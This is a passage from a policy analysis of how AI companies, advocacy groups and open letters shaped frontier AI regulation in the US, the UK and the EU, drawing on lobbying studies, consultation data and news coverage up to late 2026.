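Correia da Fonseca and colleagues chose these payoffs rather than estimating them from data. They also assume that an unsafe product harms only its user, and they acknowledge that their model leaves out wider harms such as discrimination. The model is therefore poorly suited to studying the dangers that frontier AI laws address. The victim of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have used that AI model, so the attack gives its paying customers little reason to leave.

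The model also assumes that reporters are unusually capable and independent. Each user follows a single source, no outlet has a political bias or a licensing deal with a developer, and reliable media can usually tell whether a product is safe. In practice, even the developers of the most capable AI models are often unsure whether their products are safe. The Future of Life Institute gave the work a small workshop grant, which is no reason to doubt the mathematics. Nobody has yet checked whether real users and developers respond to coverage as they do in the model.

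### Four questions for judging a case

Governments have passed too few frontier AI laws for statistical studies like De Bruycker's. Finding out whether a group influenced one of these laws requires tracing how it was made. Four questions help distinguish influence from success.

1. Was the demand on record before the decision? A group that announces its goal afterwards can pick one that resembles the result. Dated letters, bill positions and comments in a public consultation are better evidence than a later press release.

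2. Did the decision move towards the demand? The useful comparison is with officials' earlier drafts or stated plans. Comparing the result with the old law would have credited the safety group in the worked example with 55 points it did not earn.

3. Is there a documented link between the group and the change? The California committee analysis that attributed the narrowing of SB 53 to "opposition concerns" is one, though it does not say which opponent mattered most. The absence of such a record weakens a claim of influence but cannot disprove it, because private conversations may have left no trace.

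4. What else could explain the move? Public opinion may have shifted, an accident may have alarmed legislators, or another government may have acted first. Officials may also have intended the change all along, and then a group can have asked early, got what it wanted and earned a public thank-you from the minister without having influenced anything.

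## What happens in lobbying and consultations away from the news?

Journalists cover only a few of the decisions that groups try to influence. Officials make many of the others in meetings and written consultations that voters never hear about, and Culpepper expected business to do best there. Lobbying is also concentrated on a few issues. The American political scientists Baumgartner and Leech found that the most heavily lobbied 5 percent of issues in Washington attracted more than 45 percent of the lobbying, while the bottom half attracted less than 3 percent. A company working on an issue in the bottom half may have no opponents, so it could win easily even if money makes little difference on the most heavily lobbied issues.

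### Does the richer side win?

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues randomly chose 98 issues that lobbyists were working on and followed each one for four years. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional aides who had worked on these issues between 1999 and 2002, and identified 214 competing sides. About 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

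Money can still affect outcomes even if it is only weakly linked to winning. If companies spend most when they expect to lose, their money may save them from a worse defeat and still look wasted. The sample also contains only issues that somebody lobbied on. A review for the Cato Institute notes that, according to the book, money does let groups take part in the policy debate, and the concerns of poor people don't reach the congressional agenda. Bachrach and Baratz had warned that studies of open disputes would miss such concerns.

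Baumgartner and his co-authors found that the side defending existing policy had a large advantage, and often didn't need to mobilise at all. An AI company that opposes a new federal rule therefore has an advantage over the campaigners who want one. But the companies have the harder task on preemption, because the existing policy is state law.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a gloomier conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and organised interest groups. The preferences of affluent citizens and interest groups, especially business groups, helped to predict what the government did, but those of average citizens made almost no difference once Gilens and Page had accounted for the other two.

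Critics replied that the rich and the middle class seldom want different things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reported that the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. So few disagreements make it hard to tell statistically whose preferences mattered. Average citizens often got what they wanted, but Gilens and Page could attribute this to luck, because the rich wanted the same things.

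The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) offers a way to reconcile the two studies by arguing that a small, entrenched top tier of groups affects which policies pass, while total spending on each side of an issue tends to cancel out. If that is right, adding up AI lobbying budgets will reveal little. It would be more useful to know which AI companies, if any, have joined the top tier.

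### How do AI companies try to influence policy?

Much of what lobbyists do leaves no public record, so researchers have asked people who watch them work. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues report on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They studied how regulatory capture might happen, defining it as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and harms the public interest, so lobbying alone doesn't count.

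| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost the United States an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, salon dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Steering university research through funding and access to computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of the data used to train models |
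| Status | 7 | Dismissing outside experts as people who have never built anything |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored content and co-hosting media events |

A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more of the statistics and can always produce new ones. The staffer compared it to disputing strategy with the military. Another interviewee said such arguments also shut out civil society groups by turning a political question into one for specialists.

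These counts measure reputation, so they don't show how often companies use each channel or whether it works. The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random and approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Several interviewees worked for think tanks and advocacy groups that compete with companies for officials' attention. Even so, most of them did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors.

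In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, from lobbying and political donations to hyping technology and "ethics washing", and searched for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection the research group had shared among themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people read each article separately and then settled their differences. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, most often attempts to shape public debate and evasion of existing law. The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

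The readers found the categories hard to apply. Before discussing the articles, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 and had none in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers had collected themselves but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. Most lobbying is too routine to make the news, so a count of news stories will miss most of it.

Birhane and colleagues say that their results don't show whether these mechanisms changed any regulation, although they also call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their list is broader than the definition Wei's team used, because it includes ignoring copyright law, which a company can do without influencing the people who wrote it. The list is a good guide to what a researcher should look for in a particular case, but the 249 instances don't measure how much of AI policy the industry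 has captured.

### Who gives regulators evidence?

Written consultations leave a better record. Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and consider them. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that companies can exploit this process by submitting so much technical material that regulators and rival groups can't keep up, which she calls "information capture".

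Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea on AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and kept 40 consultations, run by ten agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. From the 13,698 comments these drew, they excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, because earlier work suggested that such comments rarely contain much substance. They also excluded near-identical letters from mass campaigns, supplementary attachments and files that a computer couldn't easily read, which left 2,664 comments.

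This filtering makes sense for a study of evidence, but it excluded most members of the public who commented. Individuals wrote about 80 percent of the short comments, and nearly all the rest were form letters. The results therefore describe people and organisations with the time to write at length.

A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the citations from each comment. The researchers checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. About 80 percent of what the model extracted was correct, and it found 81 to 90 percent of the citations marked by hand, depending on the type of citation. Another AI tool sorted organisations into types, with 84 percent accuracy on a test set of 100. Such errors would tend to blur the differences between groups unless they happened more often for some types than for others.

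Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The last column below multiplies that figure by the model's ratios.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Implied citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
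| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the business rate, and civil society groups cited more of every kind of source. Trade associations cited about as much research as businesses but far more legal and government sources. Companies may be leaving the legal argument to the associations that represent them, and an official who reads both gets more evidence from the industry than businesses provide on their own.

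The researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and the other groups in how often they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so unusually often, as food companies had in public health consultations. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them made 55 percent of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses.

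These results are evidence against the idea that AI companies overwhelm regulators with citations. They are less informative about what companies tell regulators without citing anyone. A developer can describe how its own model behaves, and an official may have no other source. Tran and colleagues call civil society commenters "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen the range of options that officials consider. But they didn't examine how commenters used their sources, and a long list of references doesn't make a group impartial, because a campaigner can cite thirty articles that all support the same conclusion.

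### Do agencies act on what they read?

Agencies can cite a comment without adopting its proposals. In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups.

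Agencies have a legal reason to acknowledge comments, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored important ones. According to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* in the *Yale Law Journal*, the Supreme Court has in recent years treated responding as a procedural duty in its own right. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to protect their rules in court while keeping control of the policy. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised interests submitted massive comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. A comment may therefore help its author overturn a rule in court even if it didn't change the rule.

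Other studies also find that most requests fail. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that analyse public comments, used a language model to classify 1,000 cases in which a comment matched a provision in a rule. In the model's classification, the final rule adopted wording from the comment in 13.8 percent of cases and met the concern in the agency's own words in another 15.8 percent. The agency rejected the suggestion in 35.4 percent, and the rest showed no sign of influence either way. A human checker confirmed 80 percent of the adopted-wording cases they reviewed.

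Agencies' responses also depend on what commenters ask for. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, but significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy. A group could therefore truthfully report that an agency accepted most of its suggestions, even if the agency rejected all the important ones.

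Even when the text changes in the direction a group wanted, the comment may not be the reason. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) splits Environmental Protection Agency rules into 12,243 separate obligations and checks which ones the agency revised between the draft and final versions. The agency revised 69 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed. But it also revised 51.5 percent of the others, and most revisions affected obligations that nobody had commented on. So a group that got the change it asked for would often have seen some change anyway. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, they could not establish that commenters' attention made any difference.

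Comments may still work in some cases. Yackee and Yackee (2006), which both of these 2026 studies cite, found that business comments influenced final rules while other comments did not. This is compatible with Love's results, because agencies change the text in a minority of cases and business could win most of those. Companies may also get what they want before the public sees a draft. Holm and Goodwin cite research that found extensive influence by organised interests both before and during the formal comment period.

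*Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns in federal rulemaking, finds little evidence that these campaigns make lobbying more successful. Coalitions did better when they recruited more members of Congress, but members disproportionately sided with coalitions led by business. An AI safety group with limited time might therefore do better to persuade one sympathetic representative to write to the agency than to collect thousands of identical comments.

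Nobody can yet repeat Love's test for the AI consultations. Many of the 40 have produced no binding rule, so there is no final text to compare with what the commenters wanted. It is not yet known whether the better-documented comments from universities and civil society groups persuaded officials.

### What do lobbying registers show?

US law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report each quarter how much they spent and which subjects they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each subject or which side they took. According to press reports that Wei and colleagues cite, some companies support AI regulation in public and resist it in private. The required disclosures don't reveal this.

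The consumer group Public Citizen avoided the spending problem by counting lobbyists. It found that the number working on AI rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of the 2023 total. The remaining 15 percent is an upper limit for advocacy groups, because universities and other non-business bodies hire lobbyists too. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts the same as one who worked on nothing else, so the figures measure how many lobbyists were involved rather than how much lobbying they did.

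OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, but that sum covered lobbying on many issues, including privacy and tax. One of Wei's interviewees said that 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

These figures leave out many other efforts to persuade. TechNet, one of the trade associations that sought changes to SB 53, ran a $25 million advertising campaign about the benefits of AI. The federal lobbying register generally doesn't cover such advertising, the reports and open letters on which small advocacy groups rely, or election spending by super PACs. The registers are good evidence that industry has many more lobbyists than its critics do, but Baumgartner's results are a reason not to infer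 that industry therefore wins.

### Who pays for advocates and experts?

Groups that challenge AI companies get much of their money from foundations. The laboratory at Trinity College Dublin behind the 2026 capture study has grants from the MacArthur Foundation, Luminate, the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative, the Bestseller Foundation and the European AI & Society Fund. Wei's team did its research at RAND, an American policy institute, using gifts from RAND's supporters.

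Work on catastrophic risk depends heavily on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who provide most of the money that Coefficient Giving distributes. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so he has had a financial interest in one of the companies that any rules resulting from this work would cover.

AI companies also pay for expertise, including by funding university laboratories and professorships. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues about asking a small group at an AI ethics conference, all critical of corporate influence, how many had ever had ties to Google's DeepMind. A large share said they had.

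Some donors pay for people who work inside government. In 2023 Politico reported that Google and Microsoft were among the companies funding fellows who advised members of Congress on AI. It had earlier reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying for fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Such fellows may help draft a bill or choose the witnesses for a hearing, which few outside lobbyists can do.

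Critics say this funding buys influence even if the donor never gives an instruction, because a funder can choose people who already share its views and will sincerely recommend what it wants. Critics of Open Philanthropy argued that its fellows would draw Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination, and that strict licensing rules would suit the leading laboratories. Company money raises the opposite concern, that it will weaken regulation. A former congressional staffer told Wei's team that having technical experts in an office sometimes makes the office less likely to pursue the most extreme kinds of regulation, which could reflect either industry influence or good advice.

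Defenders of the fellowships reply that Congress has little technical expertise and no budget to hire more. They argue that without outside money, staff would depend even more on what lobbyists tell them. Fellows also answer to the politician they work for, who can ignore their advice. One of Wei's interviewees added that companies have an honest reason to pay for expertise, because badly designed rules are bad for business.

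The reply is convincing about the need for experts but less so about who should choose them. A legislature could pay for the same expertise itself, so that neither Microsoft nor Moskovitz would decide which kinds of specialist it gets. It is unclear whether placed fellows have changed any decisions. A researcher could test this by comparing the bills and hearings of offices that hosted a fellow with those of offices that asked for one and didn't get one. Comparing the host offices with Congress as a whole would be misleading, because a senator who requests an AI fellow probably cared about AI already.

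## Did the 2023 open letters change government policy?

In the spring of 2023, AI researchers and executives issued two public warnings that made headlines around the world. By November, the British government had held an international summit on frontier AI and founded an institute to test the most capable models. The timing does not establish that the warnings changed British policy, because company executives and advisers were talking privately to Downing Street during the same months, and ministers had begun some of their work before either warning.

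### The pause letter

Two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. It also called for regulators dedicated to AI, oversight of highly capable systems, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the letter did not call for stopping all AI research or banning products already on the market.

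The letter got into the news largely through its famous signatories. An early report in Fortune (2023) led with Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, also signed, as his research institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatories.

British ministers did not adopt the proposed pause. On 29 March, as the letter was making news, they published a white paper that proposed no new AI law and left the technology to existing regulators. Officials must have written it before they saw the letter, so it shows what government policy was beforehand. Earlier in March, ministers had also announced a taskforce on the large models behind products like ChatGPT. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave it £100 million in April, partly to build up Britain's own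 AI capability.

### The one-sentence statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its statement on 30 May. In a single sentence, the signatories said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for any law, regulator or budget. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. But much of the coverage was about three other signatories whose own companies were building the technology: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

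Within days, Sunak said that the government was looking at the risk very carefully, and he mentioned his Downing Street meeting on 24 May with company chiefs Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The official account of that meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed, so Downing Street was already using this language six days before the statement came out.

On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Later that month he put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce, which came to focus on frontier risks. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in full and announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because a government could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand.

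At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm from AI. Several governments and leading companies also agreed to work together on testing models before release, but the agreement did not bind the companies. Afterwards, Sunak interviewed Musk on stage in London.

### How much of this was due to the letters?

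The signatories of the pause letter made specific demands, so it is possible to check which were met. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) helps with this by listing the gaps that remained in British safeguards three years later. By then ministers had renamed the testing body the AI Security Institute.

| Request in the pause letter | British position in late 2026 |
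|---|---|
| A six-month pause, or a government moratorium | None |
| New regulators dedicated to AI | None, since the institute tests models but has no regulatory powers |
| Oversight of highly capable systems | Testing that depends on companies' cooperation |
| Independent audits and certification | No general legal requirement for frontier developers |
| Liability for harm caused by AI | Rules that the committee considered inadequate |
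| Public funding for safety research | Granted, largely through the institute |

Public funding was a real gain. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's annual budget at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of its British equivalent's. But the signatories did not get the pause, their main demand, or any of the powers that would have bound companies.

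The effect of the one-sentence statement is harder to judge because a government could satisfy it just by agreeing. Its link to policy is better documented, since Sunak quoted it in the speech that announced the institute. But politicians also quote experts to justify decisions they have already made. Sunak had announced the summit more than four months before that speech, and Downing Street had accepted the statement's basic claim before it was published.

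ChatGPT and GPT-4 might have produced the same shift in policy without any letters, since they impressed ministers as well as alarming the signatories. This explains why the British government took up AI in early 2023, but it explains less well why the government turned to catastrophic risk. Its first response was a taskforce meant partly to help Britain compete. The emphasis on existential threats came in May, after two months of public warnings, and the pause letter may have helped to make that language respectable.

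The company chiefs' access to Sunak is a stronger rival explanation for what happened in May, because the official account of their meeting came out the same day. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the statement, since the same three executives delivered the message privately before signing it publicly. The researchers who also signed had no such meeting, and the record does not show whether Sunak would have listened as closely to Hinton and Bengio alone.

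Some of Sunak's advisers were already worried. Hogarth had warned in the *Financial Times* in April about a race to build "God-like AI". Matt Clifford, another investor, helped set up the taskforce and then prepare the summit, and he said publicly in June that severe dangers might be only two years away. People with these views were likely to recommend a government team that could test models, which neither letter had specifically requested. But Sunak chose Hogarth after the article appeared, so public warnings may have influenced his choice of advisers.

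Every government saw the same headlines and responded differently. The European Union continued work on a law it had proposed in 2021, and the White House obtained voluntary promises from companies. Britain organised a summit, during which the United States announced its own safety institute. The letters may explain why several governments became concerned in the same year, but how each one responded depended more on who was advising it. In Britain, the letters probably made it easier for Sunak to act and gave him an authority to cite, while company chiefs and advisers had more effect on what he did.

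### The groups left out of Bletchley

Two days before the summit, more than 100 civil society organisations told Sunak in an open letter that he had marginalised the people most affected by AI, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). Connected by Data, which campaigns on how organisations use data, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. In an extract published by UNI Global Union, the signatories called the summit "a closed-door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks. This was a version of the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They also objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules.

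In the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, the TUC's Kate Bell said AI was already affecting how people work and whom employers hire or fire, but working people had no part in the discussions. She thought the government had wasted a chance to discuss immediate threats with a wider range of people.

The few civil society groups that did get in made a similar complaint. In the AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing*, seven organisations and five individual experts said they could not speak for everyone the technology affected. They asked governments to enforce existing laws first, then to require independent testing, make companies legally liable and give regulators power to impose sanctions. They also wanted research meant to guide policy to be independent of industry. One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term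 Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so the dispute was not simply between people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms.

The protesters had plenty of members and experience. Ekklesia reported that their signatories included union confederations representing tens of millions of workers, and British Safety Council named Amnesty International among the others. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter had just over 25,000 subscribers when the pause letter came out, according to Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*. But the institute had received a cryptocurrency donation in 2021 that it valued at about $665 million. Musk also signed its letter, which was news in itself, and the heads of three leading laboratories signed the Center for AI Safety's statement.

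The two campaigns also offered reporters different stories. A call to halt the most advanced AI was new and easy to put in a headline. A complaint about a guest list mainly interested people who already followed AI policy, and Computer Weekly, a trade publication, reported it in full. Tocqueville thought members were the most important resource, and unions had far more of them than the Future of Life Institute, but that did not get them a place at Bletchley. Both organisations behind the earlier warnings were on the guest list.

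Two days before the Bletchley summit, it was too late to change who attended. The summit's declaration did mention human rights, fairness and privacy, but diplomats often include such words, and no public evidence connects them to the protest. The UK's AI Safety Institute at first studied AI's effects on society as well as its dangerous capabilities. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they stressed crime and national security, which moved it further from what the protesters had wanted.

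### From a summit to a missing bill

Sunak could announce a summit, appoint advisers and fund an institute without passing a law, just as American ambassadors could release disaster money without one. A bill needs time in Parliament, and the government controls most of that time.

Labour seemed ready to go further. Its 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Hansen recalls in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*. After the election, Keir Starmer's government repeated the idea in softer terms but did not introduce a bill. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, and his government's AI policy update of 7 September listed no such bill either.

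Campaigners outside Parliament were asking for more than Labour had promised. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. (The institute's website dates the statement to September.) Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did people as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), no country had a law specifically about superintelligence a year after the statement.

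ControlAI, a British nonprofit with a small staff, approached parliamentarians one at a time. By December 2025, more than 100 had signed its call for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. The text began by recalling the 2023 extinction warning, so the warning was still useful to campaigners long after news coverage of it had faded.

According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, the organisation then drafted a bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. It would ban any AI system that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading the human authorities responsible for it, and would let ministers restrict the "precursors" of such systems. Developers would find this test much harder to apply than California's computing threshold, because they could not easily tell whether an unfinished model might later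 evade the authorities. The bill's effect would therefore depend heavily on how ministers defined precursors.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Fewer signed than had backed ControlAI's milder request, though they were also endorsing a particular bill. The government replied that this was not the right approach. A bill of this kind rarely becomes law without government support (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). Ministers also rejected an emergency "kill switch" that Lord Clement-Jones had proposed with ControlAI's backing, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a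 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

AI minister Kanishka Narayan told an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. The country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, he said, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Breese, John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains a model on their work without permission, but that is not a ban on training. Narayan's argument also does not apply to models that companies train in America and sell in Britain.

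### Two committees ask for a law

On 14 September, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for an AI bill and a single regulator with enforcement powers. Sobel chairs the committee, so the two proposals for legislation that month were not entirely independent, but their subjects differ. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) deals mainly with discrimination, privacy and redress. Its examples include software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, which is close to what the TUC had wanted to discuss at Bletchley.

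The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee followed on 18 November with a proposal much closer to the pause letter. It wants a regulator that could pause dangerous training and block a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The next day, more than three and a half years after the pause letter, MPs held what Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI.

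The government answered the human rights committee on 20 November, six days after its two-month deadline. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, it did not commit to a bill, an oversight body with legal powers, or a statutory footing for the AI Security Institute. It stressed the role of existing regulators, as the Sunak government's white paper had in March 2023.

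### What moved Burnham?

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was close to a dangerous tipping point, because systems might soon improve themselves without human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" among G20 countries. It would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI and said he would chair it.

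ControlAI had asked in September for an international agreement through the G20, and Burnham moved towards that demand. But he proposed safeguards rather than a ban, and there is no public evidence that the parliamentarians' letter persuaded him. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes commentators who gave more credit to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, in which Burnham said the attackers had used AI, and to a letter from the AI Security Institute about growing risks. Burnham had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis the weekend before, so company chiefs still had the direct access they had enjoyed under Sunak.

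The institute's letter suggests a less direct way the 2023 campaigns could have mattered. If they helped create the institute, they helped give a later prime minister an adviser inside government whose warnings he took seriously. That influence would be real but very hard to trace, because the institute's staff were responding to what they had found in newer models.

Burnham still did not promise a bill. He told the MPs that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passed further laws, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He has a reasonable case, since the leading developers are mostly American and could withhold a product from Britain. But the G20 summit is not until November 2027, and its members include the United States, whose president has dismissed international guardrails.

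## Who shaped the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI?

British ministers could act on warnings about frontier AI without passing a law, but the European Union was already writing one. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 regulated AI by its use. It would have banned a few applications, imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants, and left most others alone. It had no rules for models that companies could adapt to thousands of uses, but the act that the EU adopted in 2024 does. Companies, governments and campaigners fought over these rules during the negotiations and again when experts drafted the accompanying code of practice.

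### What did business and other groups want?

In 2020 the Commission asked for comments on its early plans for an AI law and received 1,216 responses. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 of them, all from organisations in the EU that identified themselves. On a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important), respondents had rated six concerns about AI, such as discrimination, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight.

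| Respondents | Number | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business was less worried than everyone else and wanted laxer rules, but an average of 4.18 hardly shows opposition. The questions were broad enough for organisations with conflicting aims to give the same answer. One requirement was "clear liability and safety rules", which a company might support because clear rules are predictable. In its written comments, CCIA's European branch opposed strict liability, under which a developer can owe damages even if it was not careless.

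Business support for mandatory requirements was also lower in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, falling from about 4.4 at the bottom of the index to 4.1 at the top. Tallberg and colleagues did not study whether anyone got what they wanted, and none of the questions they used were about general-purpose models.

### Did ChatGPT put these models into the law?

Officials were working on general-purpose AI well before the public had heard of ChatGPT. Provisions on it began to appear in late 2021, according to Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*. People worried about AI's long-term dangers noticed an early text from the Council, which represents national governments. One of them pointed out that regulation of general AI was being considered for the first time, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* France, which later led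 the resistance to such rules, proposed a definition and requirements in May 2022 while it chaired the Council, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported.

The Council adopted its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out. The position covered general-purpose AI but left the Commission to define the duties later. According to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*, the text on general-purpose AI had not changed since late September. Publicity about ChatGPT therefore can't explain why governments decided to cover it.

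In March 2023, the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the rules proposed to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if they produced complex text without human oversight. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) argues that the excitement about ChatGPT sped up this debate. The organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its conclusions need some caution, but its counts come from meetings that politicians and officials registered. Members of the Parliament registered 67 meetings on AI in March, more than in any other month of 2023 that the group examined. Two-thirds of their AI meetings that year were with industry and about a tenth were with civil society.

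By June the Parliament had dropped the automatic high-risk label. Its new draft would have required developers of "foundation models" (roughly, general-purpose models) to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, said the draft covered these models only to a limited extent.

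OpenAI began lobbying against a high-risk label before it released ChatGPT. In September 2022 it argued in a seven-page paper sent to officials that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). Perrigo (2023) made the paper public in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, which came out a few days after the Parliament had voted, too late to affect the result. Chander told the magazine that published the article that OpenAI "got what they asked for", as International Business Times reported. That describes the outcome fairly, but Microsoft and Google had asked for much the same thing, so OpenAI's own contribution is unclear.

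### Why did France, Germany and Italy change course?

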